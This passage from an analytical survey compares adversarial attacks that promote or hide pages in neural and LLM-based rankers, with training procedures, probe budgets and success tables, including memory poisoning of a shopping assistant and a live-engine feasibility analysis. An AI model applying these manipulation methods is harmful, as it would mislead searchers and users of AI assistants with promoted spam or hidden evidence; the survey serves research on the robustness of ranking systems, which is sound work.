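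A reward based on rank would usually be zero, so RELEVANT compares the page's surrogate score with that of an anchor, a page somewhat higher in the list. Let $\Delta_q$ be the page's lead over its anchor for query $q$. The reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}-\xi & \text{if } \Delta_q<0 \text{ for any query,}\\ \max_q \Delta_q + \text{a bonus for natural text} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\xi$ is a fixed penalty. Suppose the page leads by 0.4 for "descale a kettle" and trails by 0.1 for "remove limescale". The edit gets the penalty, because one query failed. If the leads are 0.4 and 0.1, the reward is 0.4 plus the bonus. Raising the weaker lead to 0.3 wouldn't increase the reward directly, which seems odd for a method meant to help every query. But the anchor moves up once the page has gained enough places for all the queries, so the weaker ones still matter later on.

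Liu and colleagues tested this on 200 groups of 20 queries, with ten pages per group whose average ranks were between 95 and 100. The first two columns give the share of pages that rose for at least that many of the queries:

| Attack | All 20 queries | At least 15 | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RELEVANT, trigger | 48.6% | 93.4% | 36.7 places |
| Random query terms as a trigger | 33.9% | 87.9% | 32.6 places |
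| PAT | 27.5% | 81.1% | 21.6 places |
| RELEVANT, synonyms | 40.1% | 89.2% | 27.8 places |
| PRADA | 15.3% | 72.4% | 16.9 places |

Adapting the attack to the whole group clearly helped, but even RELEVANT's triggers moved a page into the top ten in only 6.5% of cases. Using the real ranker in place of the surrogate hardly changed the results.

The tests of RELEVANT used the same query groups and pages as its training. This is fair if the attacker already has a page and a topic in mind and trains RELEVANT for them, but it doesn't show that a trained RELEVANT would work on a new page. The surrogate also goes out of date. In a test that kept adding documents and retraining the real ranker, the surrogate needed fresh lists after every update, and the share of pages that rose for all 20 queries still fell from 48.6% to 37.7%.

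*Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, de Rijke and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to edits of different sizes with a method called RL-MARA. One learned component finds weak spots in the page and decides whether to change a word, a phrase or a sentence there. Another chooses which changes to make, up to 25 words in total. The reward is the gain in surrogate score divided by the number of words changed, plus a ChatGPT rating of how natural the result is. Against a BERT ranker, RL-MARA moved 36.9% of documents from the bottom of a 100-document list into the top ten, compared with 18.3% for PAT and 9.6% for PRADA.

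### Can a public ranker replace the surrogate?

An attacker could avoid collecting the thousands of lists needed to train a surrogate if an ordinary public ranker worked just as well. Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *EMPRA*, call their attack "surrogate-agnostic", which means that it needs a ranker but can use any one, including one that was not trained on the real engine's results.

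EMPRA turns each sentence of the target passage into a vector, moves the vector in small steps towards an anchor text, such as the query or the top-ranked passage, and converts the result back into words. It then tries each new sentence at every position in the passage and picks the version with the best combined score for coherence and relevance. EMPRA uses no ranker until this scoring step, where the attacker's own ranker provides the relevance score.

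Bigdeli and colleagues tested EMPRA with several rankers in this role, on 10,000 target passages. The real ranker was MiniLM.

| Ranker that picks the sentence | Lists needed to train it | 51st–100th into the top ten | 996th–1,000th into the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 6,837 | 95.6% | 64.9% |
| Surrogate | 200 | 83.1% | 47.5% |
| Four public rankers | 0 | 74.3–85.2% | 35.1–47.6% |

The paper's headline figures of almost 96% and 65% therefore come from a surrogate trained on 6,837 lists, even though the abstract says that EMPRA doesn't rely on surrogates. EMPRA still works well with public rankers. The surrogate trained on 200 lists did no better than the best public ranker, so an attacker who can collect only a few hundred lists may gain nothing from them.

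Bigdeli and colleagues also tested older attacks with their best surrogate and with one of the public rankers. For passages that started between 51st and 100th, these are the shares that reached the top ten:

| Attack | With the surrogate | With a public ranker |
|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| PAT | 30.6% | 2.7% |
| EMPRA | 95.6% | 74.3% |
| Adding the query to the front | 86.9% (no ranker needed) | 86.9% (no ranker needed) |

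PAT almost stops working without a surrogate trained on the real ranker's lists, which fits its dependence on that ranker's particular weaknesses. PRADA rarely gets passages into the top ten with either surrogate. It raised 71.9% of passages from the very bottom when using the public ranker, compared with 68.0% when using the trained surrogate. This agrees with the earlier finding that PRADA's success depends little on the surrogate's gradient.

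PRADA's 3.5% also makes its 96.7% success rate less impressive, since a page can rise and still be far from the top. But the results also depend on the text. When Liu and colleagues compared PRADA with RL-MARA on full documents that started between 30th and 60th in a list of 100, PRADA moved 69.3% of them into the top ten.

The last row of the table shows the result of pasting the query in front of the passage. This takes no probes, surrogate or training, yet it beat EMPRA with any of the public rankers. The more elaborate attacks are worthwhile only if someone is checking for such obvious edits.

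### CRAFT: training an LLM on rank changes

*Led to Mislead*, by Bigdeli and colleagues, presents CRAFT, which trains the model that writes the attack instead of a surrogate ranker that scores it. Because surrogates imitate the real ranker imperfectly, CRAFT learns directly from rank changes. Training has three stages.

In the first, an LLM (Qwen3-32B) reads the query, the target passage and the five top-ranked passages, and writes several candidate sentences. CRAFT inserts each sentence at every possible position and checks the passage's new rank. If no version of the passage reaches the top ten, CRAFT gives the LLM the best attempts and has it try again, for up to five rounds.

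The second stage trains other LLMs to reproduce the sentences that worked. CRAFT keeps only the clearest successes, in which a passage ranked 51st–100th rose to the top ten, or one ranked in the bottom five of 1,000 rose to the top 50.

The third stage goes back to pairs. The trained LLM writes several new sentences for the same passage, and CRAFT checks the rank that each one achieves. It pairs the best sentence that reached the top ten, $s^+$, with the best one that didn't, $s^-$. If one sentence moves the passage to fourth and another to eleventh, the training example is "fourth above eleventh". The loss is

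$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\log \pi(s^+) - \log \pi(s^-)]\bigr),$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the probability that the LLM would write sentence $s$, $\sigma(x)$ is $1/(1+e^{-x})$, and $\beta$ here controls how strongly the preference counts. This has the same form as PAT's loss, with the LLM's log-probabilities in place of the surrogate's scores. A surrogate learns which page the ranker prefers, while CRAFT learns which attack it prefers.

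Bigdeli and colleagues report that the trained LLMs promoted more passages than earlier attacks, including PRADA, PAT and EMPRA. The LLMs were trained using MiniLM as the ranker, but their attacks also transferred to four other rankers, one of which is an LLM.

In the training data, the best sentence that the first-stage search found for each passage moved 62.2% of passages ranked 51st–100th into the top ten, and 29.1% of those ranked in the bottom five. These figures describe the best of many attempts, so they don't measure how well the trained LLM writes. They are also lower than the 86.9% and 47.8% that EMPRA's tests found for simply adding the query, with the same ranker and similar targets. The ban on sentences that contain or answer the query probably explains much of the difference.

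Bigdeli and colleagues say that the trained LLM needs no further access to the real ranker, but their procedure for using it may still require that access. They retrieve the top passages with a ranker, have the LLM write several sentences, insert each at different positions, re-rank every version and keep the best. If they re-rank with the real ranker, the attack still uses a probe for every version. An attacker could avoid these probes by accepting the first sentence or choosing with their own ranker, but might then get worse results.

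### How many probes come first?

Even if CRAFT needs no probes at writing time, it needs many beforehand. Its training data covers 10,000 targets, ten for each of 1,000 queries. Collecting the top passages takes 1,000 probes, and testing one sentence in one position for each target takes another 10,000. The real number must be much higher, because CRAFT tests several sentences in several positions. The paper gives no total, but if the LLM writes five sentences per round and each passage has four possible positions, one round would take 200,000 probes. The first attempt plus five rounds of revision could then take up to 1.2 million, and the third stage adds more.

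| Attack | Probes before the attack | Probes per target during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| PRADA | One for each training query | Up to 50 for a document, 20 for a passage |
| PAT | 6,980 | None, once the attacker has seen the top three passages |
| EMPRA | 0, 200 or 6,837, depending on the ranker | None, once the attacker has seen the top passage |
| CRAFT | At least 11,000, and probably hundreds of thousands | None, or one for each version tested |

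An attacker with a single page would be far better off with *Attack-in-the-Chain*, which uses 25 probes per page. Training CRAFT takes 200,000 probes, enough to attack 8,000 pages that way, so it makes sense only for someone who wants to promote pages in bulk.

CRAFT's early probes are also harder to carry out than a surrogate's, because nearly every one tests a different edited passage that a live engine would first have to index. A realistic attacker would probably train CRAFT on a ranker they can run themselves, as Bigdeli and colleagues did with MiniLM, which anyone can download. The probes then take only computing time. But the downloaded ranker is a substitute for the real one, so the attack again depends on how similar the two are.

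## How much stronger are attacks with scores or gradients?

In published tests, the advantage of gradients ranges from very large to none, and in several of them the attacker with less access did better. Some of this spread reflects real differences between rankers, but most of the tests varied something besides access. An attacker who has the ranker's weights can ignore them and run a rank-only attack, so extra access can't weaken the best possible attack. When a gradient attack does worse than a rank-only one, either it was poorly designed to use the extra access or it was tested under harder conditions.

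### Order Attack with and without gradients

Zhou and colleagues ran their Order Attack on the same image rankers in both ways. The rank-only version maximises $\tau_S$, which counts how many pairs of chosen products are in the wanted order. The gradient version minimises

$$L = \sum_{i<j} \max\bigl(0,\ f(\tilde q, c_i) - f(\tilde q, c_j)\bigr),$$

where $\tilde q$ is the altered photo, $c_1, c_2, \dots$ are the chosen products in the wanted order, and $f$ here is the distance between photo and product, so a smaller value means a higher rank. This is a hinge loss with a margin of zero, so the attacker can see progress before any product changes place.

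These are the results for five products, with colour changes of up to 4/255 and the full list visible. Before the attack, the products' average rank is 3.

| Photos | Attack | $\tau_S$ | Pairs in the wanted order | Products' average rank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Online Products | Gradients | 0.932 | 97% | 975 |
| Stanford Online Products | Gradients, keeping products near the top | 0.448 | 72% | 6 |
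| Stanford Online Products | Ranks only (NES) | 0.283 | 64% | 17 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gradients | 0.561 | 78% | 28 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gradients, keeping products near the top | 0.412 | 71% | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ranks only (NES) | 0.416 | 71% | 4 |

The gradient attack scores 0.932, which is close to perfect, but it pushes the five products to around 975th place on average. On a service that shows 50 results, most shoppers would probably see none of them. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a second loss term, of adjustable strength, that pulls the chosen products back up.

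Two intermediate settings of this term allow a fairer comparison on Stanford Online Products. The gradient attack scores 0.634 when the products end up around 23rd on average, and 0.596 when they end up around eighth or ninth. NES, which uses only ranks here, leaves them in between, around 17th. With the products in similar positions, then, the gradient attack orders about 80% of pairs correctly and NES orders 64%. The gradient attack is still clearly better, but its lead in score is only about half the gap between 0.932 and 0.283.

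On Fashion-MNIST, the gradient attack's advantage disappears once it has to keep the products near the top. With ten products, NES does better, scoring 0.377 and leaving them around eighth, while the gradient attack scores 0.282 and leaves them around 12th. NES works directly on $\tau_S$, the measure that grades both attacks, while the gradient attack works on a substitute, so this result doesn't mean that ranks contain more information than gradients. Zhou and colleagues also suspect that the step size contributes. Fashion-MNIST pictures lie close together in the ranker's vector space, so even the smallest possible step, 1/255 per colour value, can reshuffle much of the list.

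The size of the photos may explain why gradients help more on Stanford Online Products. A gradient covers every colour value at once, whereas a rank-only attacker needs more probes as the number of values grows. A Fashion-MNIST picture has 784 values. NES had the same 1,000 probes for the larger product photos and could change them only on a coarser grid. But the two collections also use different networks, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from size.

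### Text attacks with a surrogate

Liu and colleagues tested RELEVANT, an attack that raises one page's ranking for a whole group of queries. A white-box version, which uses gradients from the real ranker, did barely better than the usual version, which trains a surrogate on ranked lists. Their second collection, ClueWeb09, consists of unprocessed web pages and has smaller query groups than the first.

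| Edit | Access | MS MARCO: rose for every query | MS MARCO: average rise | ClueWeb09: rose for every query | ClueWeb09: average rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added phrase | Ranks, through a surrogate | 48.6% | 36.7 places | 70.0% | 32.1 places |
| Added phrase | White-box | 49.8% | 37.2 places | 69.5% | 32.2 places |
| Synonyms | Ranks, through a surrogate | 40.1% | 27.8 places | 56.4% | 26.5 places |
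| Synonyms | White-box | 40.8% | 28.4 places | 56.2% | 26.5 places |

Both versions use gradients, since a surrogate also has gradients. The comparison therefore measures how much weaker the attack becomes when the attacker imitates the ranker imperfectly, and here the difference is close to zero.

The real ranker was unusually easy to imitate, though, as in the PRADA tests. It and the surrogate were both BERT models, and the attacker trained the surrogate on queries from the same search task. A commercial engine would be much harder to imitate.

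A poor match can make an attack much weaker, as PAT's near-failure with a public ranker showed. RELEVANT may be less sensitive to the match because part of its success comes from adding words that any competent ranker would score highly. In one example, its phrase for a group of searches about all-inclusive resorts was "all inclusive resort was".

Liu and colleagues support their result by showing that the two rankers are about equally good. On MS MARCO, the real ranker scores 38.6 and the surrogate 35.4 on a standard measure of how high the first relevant page appears. But two equally good rankers can still rank most pages differently, so overlap between their lists would be better evidence. Liu and colleagues also write that for the white-box test they "set the surrogate model as the target", which could mean that they attacked the surrogate itself. If so, the white-box rows are for a slightly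 different ranker than the other rows.

### Why did gradient attacks do worst in GEO-Bench?

Nimase and colleagues compared 15 ways of promoting an item in a list ranked by an LLM. They used 729 target items, mostly products, in 83 lists from five datasets. Four LLMs served as rankers, with Llama-3.1-8B as the main one. The score is the normalised rank gain,

$$\frac{\text{rank before} - \text{rank after}}{L-1},$$

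for a list of $L$ items. Moving from last to first scores 1, and in a list of ten, each place is worth 0.11.

| Attack | Access to the ranker | Tuned on the deployed prompt? | Normalised gain | Places gained in a list of ten | Targets moved to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three gradient attacks (STS, RAF, StealthRank) | Weights | No | 0.013–0.031 | 0.1–0.3 | 0–10% |
| One LLM-written addition | None | No | 0.053 | 0.5 | 7% |
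| Six strongest LLM rewrites | None | No | 0.079–0.125 | 0.7–1.1 | 9–22% |
| Tree search (TAP) | Ranks | Yes | 0.179 | 1.6 | 24% |

Surprisingly, the attacks with the most access were the weakest. The third column explains much of this. An LLM ranker receives a prompt containing its instructions and the list of items. TAP tested every candidate text on the deployed system, so it tuned its text to the real prompt without having to read it. The gradient attacks had access to the model's weights but tuned their text on their own prompts, and Nimase and colleagues then scored that text under a different prompt. A string of tokens that works because of how the network processes it alongside certain words may have little effect when those words change.

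This is a realistic handicap, because someone who downloads a public model doesn't usually know the instructions a shop gives it. But it means the table compares a gradient attack tuned without the deployed prompt to an attack tuned on rankings produced with it. Nimase and colleagues say the direct test of their result would be to tune a gradient attack on the deployed prompt, which would separate the effect of having the weights from the effect of the prompt.

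Another of their experiments suggests that the handicap could be large. They scored texts produced by StealthRank's released code twice on the same ranker. The average gain was 0.25 under StealthRank's own evaluation script and 0.05 under the shared test. The prompt may account for only part of the drop, because the two scripts also format the products and word the query differently, and only the shared test takes the median over ten product orders. Still, the drop of 0.20 is larger than the gap between TAP and any of the gradient attacks.

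RAF's average gain also depends on how the datasets are weighted. RAF gained 0.18 on Ragroll, the largest dataset, but lost ground on two others. Its average is 0.026 when each dataset counts equally and 0.097 when each target counts equally, and the second figure puts it above the single LLM-written addition. STS produced usable text for only 30 of the 729 targets. Computing time doesn't explain the result, since StealthRank used about 430 GPU hours and RAF about 400, compared with 300 for TAP.

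The rewrites show how far an attacker can get without access to the ranker. An LLM rewrites the whole description in a fixed style, for example by adding quotations or statistics. The best of these rewrites, which combines several styles, gained 0.125. TAP gained more, but the difference isn't statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The rewrites also had two advantages unrelated to access. They change the whole description, while TAP only adds text at the end, and GPT-4o-mini wrote them, while a smaller model wrote TAP's additions.

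Nimase and colleagues also tested the finished texts on other rankers with the same prompt. TAP had received rank feedback only from Llama, but its texts gained 0.160 on Qwen2.5-14B and 0.187 on Mistral-7B. Their effect was therefore not specific to Llama's weights, though some of it may have been specific to the prompt. The best rewrite gained 0.279 on Mistral, well ahead of TAP. On GPT-4o-mini, the LLM whose rankings were hardest to change, the two gained 0.082 and 0.096.

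The ordering also depends on the type of ranker. On a cross-encoder, which scores each item separately, StealthRank gained 0.115 and TAP 0.129. Nimase and colleagues suggest that StealthRank's garbled text repeats product words, which would make the item look like a closer match to the query. Gradient attacks in this benchmark were thus weak mainly against LLMs that read a whole list under an unfamiliar prompt.

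### Three levels of access to one retrieval system

*GraphRAG-LTM* comes closer to varying access alone. Tang and colleagues attack systems that retrieve ten passages for a question, follow links between facts in those passages to find more evidence, and have an LLM write the answer. The attacker changes words in the question to push the ten original passages down, and has one of three levels of access:

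- Ranks only.
- The retriever's gradients as well.
- Gradients, plus the power to delete 5% of the linked facts gathered for the question.

Let $r_i$ be the new rank of original passage $i$ and $K$ the number of passages retrieved. The rank-only attacker minimises the weighted total described earlier, divided by $K$:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_i w_i \max(K - r_i + 1,\ 0),$$

where the weight $w_i$ roughly halves with each place down the original list. (The published formula also multiplies each term by 1 if the passage is still in the top $K$ and by 0 if it isn't, but the maximum already takes care of that.) With $K=3$, the weights are 7/11, 3/11 and 1/11, and the loss starts at 0.85. Moving the top passage to third and the others up one place lowers it to 0.55. Removing the third passage altogether lowers it only to 0.82, so the attacker gains far more by demoting the best evidence.

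The gradient attacker replaces the rank with a smooth version computed from the scores $s$:

$$\hat r_i = 1 + \sum_{j\neq i} \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_j - s_i}{\tau}\right), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

A competitor far ahead adds almost 1 to the smooth rank, one far behind adds almost 0, and a tied one adds 0.5. In the kettle example, with $\tau=1$, page D has a smooth rank of 3.51. Raising its score from 6.0 to 6.05 leaves it in fourth place but changes the smooth rank to 3.49. The gradient attacker can follow these small changes, which the rank-only attacker can't see.

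The table averages results over three question collections and three retrievers. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls when an answer misses correct words or adds wrong ones. Evidence F1 falls when the evidence misses sentences needed to answer the question or includes unneeded ones.

| Access | Answer F1, LLaMA3-8B | Answer F1, Qwen3-8B | Evidence F1, LLaMA3-8B | Evidence F1, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
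| No attack | 30.8 | 36.4 | 36.6 | 37.7 |
| Ranks only | 19.8 | 19.7 | 33.2 | 33.7 |
| Ranks and gradients | 14.7 | 15.0 | 32.8 | 33.7 |
| Gradients and deleted facts | 13.9 | 14.1 | 30.9 | 31.9 |

The attack using only ranks did 68% as much damage to LLaMA's answers as the gradient attack, and 78% as much to Qwen's. The gradient attack did more damage in all 18 combinations of collection, retriever and LLM.

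But the gradient attack did hardly any more damage to the evidence than the rank-only attack, even though both aim to demote the original passages. On the HotpotQA questions with the mxbai retriever and LLaMA, the rank-only attack cut evidence F1 from 38.3 to 33.7, while the gradient attack cut it only to 34.8. Yet answer F1 fell from 55.2 to 39.2 with the rank-only attack and to 32.3 with the gradient attack.

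The mismatch could arise because the two attacks are allowed different words. The rank-only attack chooses from WordNet, a dictionary of synonyms, while the gradient attack can insert any token in the retriever's vocabulary. Both must pass the same similarity check, but a token that isn't a synonym is more likely to garble the question. The LLM presumably reads the altered question, so it may answer badly even when given the right evidence. Running both attacks with the same candidate words would show how much the gradients contribute.

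Deleting facts gives the attacker a different kind of power, since it changes the system's data as well as drawing on more knowledge of it. This matters most when the system could otherwise recover. With the BGE retriever on HotpotQA, rank-only edits lowered evidence F1 only slightly, from 38.3 to 37.9. Deletions alone lowered it to 37.0, but combining them with the edits lowered it to 31.3. Tang and colleagues think the links normally help the system recover evidence that a slightly altered question has missed.

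### Attacks without probes or the user's query

An attacker who wants to hide a document may not need to see ranks. In *Someone Hid It!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) attack retrievers built from LLMs without sending a probe, seeing the other documents or knowing what users will search for. They add ten tokens to the end of a document so that searches on its topic no longer find it.

The method replaces the unknown query with invented ones. An LLM reads the document and writes several queries that it might answer. Using a surrogate $g$ that turns text into vectors, the attacker looks for an edited document $d'$ that solves

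$$\min_{d'}\ \max_{X}\ \text{sim}\bigl(g(d'),\, g(X)\bigr),$$

where $X$ stands for the invented queries. The attack alternates between two moves. It changes the ten tokens to take the document away from its closest query, and then it changes the queries to bring them back towards the document. A document that stays far from queries that keep chasing it will probably also be far from a real query that the attacker never saw.

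Li and colleagues expect the edit to transfer because good retrievers all place texts on one topic near each other. Their theorem is, roughly, that if the surrogate places the edited document outside its topic, another good retriever will probably do the same. But the proof assumes that the document has actually left the topic, when only the surrogate's placement of it has changed. Experiments are needed to determine whether other retrievers also place it outside the topic.

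The next table shows the share of relevant documents that each retriever still found in its top 50, averaged over four subjects. GCG, a gradient attack, used the same surrogate. Both GCG and PRADA received the real query, and PRADA could also probe the retriever and train on 10% of the data.

| Retriever | No attack | GCG | PRADA | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 44.2% | 42.4% | 42.5% | 37.5% |
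| Jina v3 | 43.4% | 42.2% | 42.0% | 40.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 41.9% | 40.2% | 40.2% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 33.3% | 32.7% | 32.8% | 32.9% |

The attack with the least information usually did the most damage, but most of the effects are small. The largest is on Qwen1.5-7B, a bigger model from the same family as the surrogate, Qwen1.5-4B. Using the surrogate's word vectors, the numbers that represent each word before the network processes it, instead of the network's final output helped the attack a great deal on Qwen1.5-7B but made little consistent difference on Jina or Gemma. That would make sense if the two Qwen models represent words in similar ways. PRADA's poor result may also have little to do with access, since it was designed to promote pages using synonyms.

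The method is much weaker at promotion. When Li and colleagues reversed it to promote a randomly chosen document for unrelated queries, the document's chance of appearing in the top 50 rose only from 0.23% to 0.60%. They don't expect the reversed method to help an already relevant document outrank competing documents.

*Visual Inception* (2026) gives a better-matched estimate of how much an attacker loses without any access. The attack hides a signal in an image that a shopping assistant stores in its memory, so that the assistant later retrieves the image and recommends the attacker's product. It succeeded 81.2% of the time when the attacker tuned the image on the assistant's own image network, and 68.8% when the assistant used a different one. The loss was about 30 points for DINOv2, which was trained without the text captions that most of the others learn from. The paper tested these attacks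 in a simulated shop, where an image only has to be retrieved and then influence the assistant, so the figures can't be converted into places in a search ranking.

### Scores against ranks with equal probes

Few experiments compare score-based and rank-only attacks on the same ranker with the same number of probes. The image and text experiments above mostly compare rank-only attacks with gradient attacks. *GraphRAG-LTM*, for example, doesn't test an attacker who sees scores but not weights. It limits both its rank-only and gradient attacks to five rounds of substitutions, which doesn't guarantee an equal number of probes.

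*A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2020) comes close to a direct comparison, with two versions of one attack on systems that recommend products partly from their photos. The score version makes many small changes to a product's photo, records how each one changes the product's score, and solves a set of linear equations for the gradient. The rank version has to start by estimating the scores, which it does by assuming that they follow a bell curve and giving each rank the score it would have on that curve.

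In a list of 100 products, climbing from 50th to 40th would then count as a gain of about 0.25 standard deviations, and climbing from 12th to 2nd as about 0.88. The attacker doesn't know the curve's real width, but a wrong width changes the gradient's length but not its direction.

The reconstruction still misses any score change that doesn't affect the rank, and it gives tied products different scores. It also has no rank to convert when the product isn't in the visible list. In that case, the paper adds a stand-in user with similar tastes whose list includes the product, and estimates the gradient from that list until the product appears in the real user's list.

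Zhou and colleagues' setup would allow a cleaner test. The loss $L$ in their gradient attack depends only on distances, so an attacker who sees scores could minimise it with NES, using the same 1,000 probes and the same limit on colour changes as the rank-only attack. Any difference in the final order would come from the type of feedback. JD SnapShop returned scores with its results, so the same comparison could have been made on a commercial service.

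## What would promoting a page on a live search engine require?

An attacker trying to promote a page on a live search engine using ranks alone would have to publish each edit, wait for the engine to process it, and then work out whether the edit or something else had changed the page's rank. Experiments on text ranking have no such wait and keep nearly everything else fixed, so their success rates are a poor guide to how well a live attack would work.

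### From an edit to a new rank

In the laboratory, the ranker re-scores PRADA's edited page after every synonym swap, against the same 99 competitors. On the web, an edit has to get through five steps before its author learns anything:

1. The author publishes the new version.
2. The engine's crawler, the program that downloads pages, comes back to the page.
3. The engine replaces the old version in its index.
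4. First-stage retrieval picks the page as a candidate for the query.
5. The engine ranks the candidates, and the page lands within the visible range.

Step 4 could undo an edit that works in the laboratory. Wu and colleagues took their 100 candidates from first-stage methods that match the exact words of the query, and kept the list fixed during the attack. On a live engine, a synonym that improves the page's position in the re-ranker might replace one of the words that got the page onto the list, and the page could drop off it. Wu and colleagues left testing on a real search engine to future work.

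The wait depends on how often the crawler returns, which varies a lot between sites. If every rank check needs its own crawl, the attacks described earlier would take this long:

| Attack | Rank checks | One crawl a day | One crawl a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA on a full document | 50 | 50 days | 350 days |
| PRADA on a short passage | 20 | 20 days | 140 days |
| *Attack-in-the-Chain* | 25 | 25 days | 175 days |

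An attacker could shorten this. *Attack-in-the-Chain* compares five versions of a page in each of its five rounds, so an attacker who put each version on its own page would need only five crawls. But the engine might show only one of these pages because they would be nearly identical. The attacker could also make all 50 of PRADA's swaps at once and check the rank once, but would not know which swaps had helped.

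The delay matters much less for attacks that don't check ranks while writing. PAT and EMPRA choose their text using a ranker that the attacker runs, so they need only one crawl to put the finished page in the index. Bigdeli and colleagues make a similar argument for CRAFT, calling continuous access to the target ranker impractical under realistic conditions, but the delay would still affect CRAFT's training.

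*Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* (Goren, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that edits documents to raise their rank. The researchers trained it on 3,399 sentence replacements in 57 documents, about 60 per document, each with the rank change it caused. On a live search engine, someone who owned all 57 pages would have to wait for a new crawl after each replacement, so collecting the data would take about two months at one crawl a day, or more than a year at one a week. The researchers used their own ranker instead, and note that the wait for the next indexing makes the procedure difficult with commercial engines.

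A crawl isn't guaranteed either. For an experiment on Google and Bing in *Boosting Big Brother* (2023), Boucher, Pajola and colleagues published a site with eight versions of each of 100 encyclopedia articles. They spent a year trying to get Google to index every page, but some were never indexed. Bing indexed even fewer, although the researchers put up a second copy of the site.

The successful tests on JD SnapShop and Bing Visual Search avoided this wait because they altered the query photo, which needs no indexing. They therefore don't show whether a page owner could also succeed.

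### What else moves a page?

If the page has moved up one place by the time the attacker sees its new rank, the edit may not have caused the move.

Competitors edit their pages too. Goren and colleagues ran contests in which authors rewrote short documents to rank higher in lists of five, and they tracked what would have happened to a document that nobody edited. Its average rank worsened from 3.133 to 3.399 over one round. If an attacker had edited a page in that contest and its rank had stayed the same, the edit would probably have helped, but the rank alone would not have shown it.

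In an analysis of older contest data, untouched documents rose by 0.292 places on average. The analysis left out documents that started in first place, since they could not rise. The rest started at about position 3.5 on average, and reshuffling tends to pull them towards the middle of the list. The same effect could make a live attack look more successful than it was, because attackers choose pages that rank badly, and some of those would rise anyway.

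Results also depend on who is searching. *Algorithmically Curated Lies* (2024) reports an audit from June 2022, in which automated users searched Google, Bing and Yandex for a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. All three engines returned more false content for searches in Russian, and searchers in Germany were more likely to see results that promoted the story. *Scaling up Search Engine Audits* (2021) notes that even the searcher's IP address could distort a comparison. An attacker who checks a page's rank from one place before an edit and from another afterwards may mistake a difference between the places for an effect of the edit.

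Search companies also update their rankers, tailor some results to the user, and test new ranking methods on part of their traffic. An attacker who sees only the list can't tell which of these has affected it. Automated checks on Google are now also subject to the swapped results that rank trackers found in autumn 2026. At the rate Nozzle measured, about two in every 50 checks would show a drop that hadn't happened.

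AI answers vary even when nobody has edited anything. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 14 shopping questions to eight AI assistants, three times each, and recorded whether each answer named a particular brand. The three runs agreed in only 71% of cases. In the other 29%, comparing one answer from before an edit with one from after it could have shown a change that was due only to chance.

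Suppose an attack works one place at a time, and each reading of the page's rank is correct half the time, one place too high a quarter of the time, and one place too low a quarter of the time (invented figures). The attacker reads the rank once before a swap and once after it.

| True effect of the swap | Rank seems to improve | Rank seems unchanged or worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 69% |
| Up one place | 69% | 31% |

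PRADA keeps a swap whenever the rank improves. If the attacker rechecked the rank before each swap, they would keep about 16 of 50 useless swaps and discard nearly a third of the swaps that really raised the page one place.

An attacker can compensate for noise in the rankings by taking repeated readings, but detecting a one-place gain at the usual statistical thresholds takes about eight readings of each version of the page. Readings taken minutes apart probably share the same errors, so this estimate assumes one reading a day. With daily crawls, PRADA's 50 swaps would then take about 400 days instead of 50. With weekly crawls, the noise adds much less time, because the attacker can take seven of the eight readings while waiting for the next crawl.

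Large jumps in rank are easier to distinguish from noise, because in this model noise alone can't produce an apparent rise of more than two places. An attacker on a live engine would therefore do better with a few big edits than with many small ones, but readers are also more likely to notice big edits.

### Signals that wording doesn't control

Google also ranks pages by links and clicks, which rewording a page doesn't directly change. Goren and colleagues used a ranker based only on features of the text, and they say a practical version of their program would need to change more than content.

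Other signals can limit how far rewording raises a page. Suppose the final score is 40% text match and 60% everything else (again invented), and a page scores 0.6 on text and 0.2 on the rest, for a total of 0.36. If the page in tenth place scores 0.65, even a perfect text score of 1 would raise the attacker's page only to 0.52. The attacker sees the page rise and then stop, without learning why.

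Clicks pose another problem for an attacker. A page ranked 60th gets few visitors, so it has little chance to accumulate clicks. If an edit lifts it onto the first page, searchers who find it useless may click on other results, and the engine could push it back down. The drop may take weeks to appear, and by then the attacker has made other edits.

The reputation of the hosting site can matter more than the page. According to *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (2024), the top 20 Google results for the Chinese phrase for "USA diploma" on 26 September 2023 were all spam advertising fake certificates. The spammers had exploited websites that repeat part of a web address as text on the page, so the adverts appeared under other organisations' names. They hadn't broken into anyone's server or written better pages than their competitors.

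Tang and colleagues found that AI answers depend on the host in a similar way. They studied a Chinese network of accounts that publishes paid promotional articles, and checked which accounts the assistants cited. Of the 62 accounts that had written about the test brands on Baijiahao, a publishing platform owned by the search company Baidu, 13 were cited by at least one assistant. On the video platform Bilibili, which also hosts articles, 4 of 391 were cited. Baidu's own assistant, Wenxin, took 27% of its citations in this test from Baijiahao. An article can reach an AI answer because it is on Baijiahao, even though no editor has reviewed it.

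Duplicate removal can also hide a page regardless of its relevance. When Boucher and colleagues searched their own site for the exact title of an article, Google didn't always show the ordinary version. They suspect it treated this version and two of the altered ones as duplicates and picked one at random. An attacker testing several versions of a page could easily mistake a version's absence for the result of a bad edit.

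### How much is a one-place rise worth?

Under the usual success rate, a page that climbs from 60th to 59th counts as a success. With ten results per page, both positions are on the sixth page, where few people look. PRADA's published example, a rise from 60th to 35th, moves the target only to the fourth page.

Bigdeli and colleagues report several measures for the same attacks, all against the MiniLM ranker. The CRAFT rows show results for the stronger of its two trained LLMs.

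| Attack | Starting rank | Success rate | Reached the top ten | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 51–100 | 59.8% | 1.2% | up 13.4 places |
| PAT | 51–100 | 46.8% | 1.4% | down 3.3 places |
| CRAFT | 51–100 | 99.4% | 44.5% | up 59.7 places |
| PRADA | 996–1,000 | 74.3% | 0.0% | up 75.5 places |
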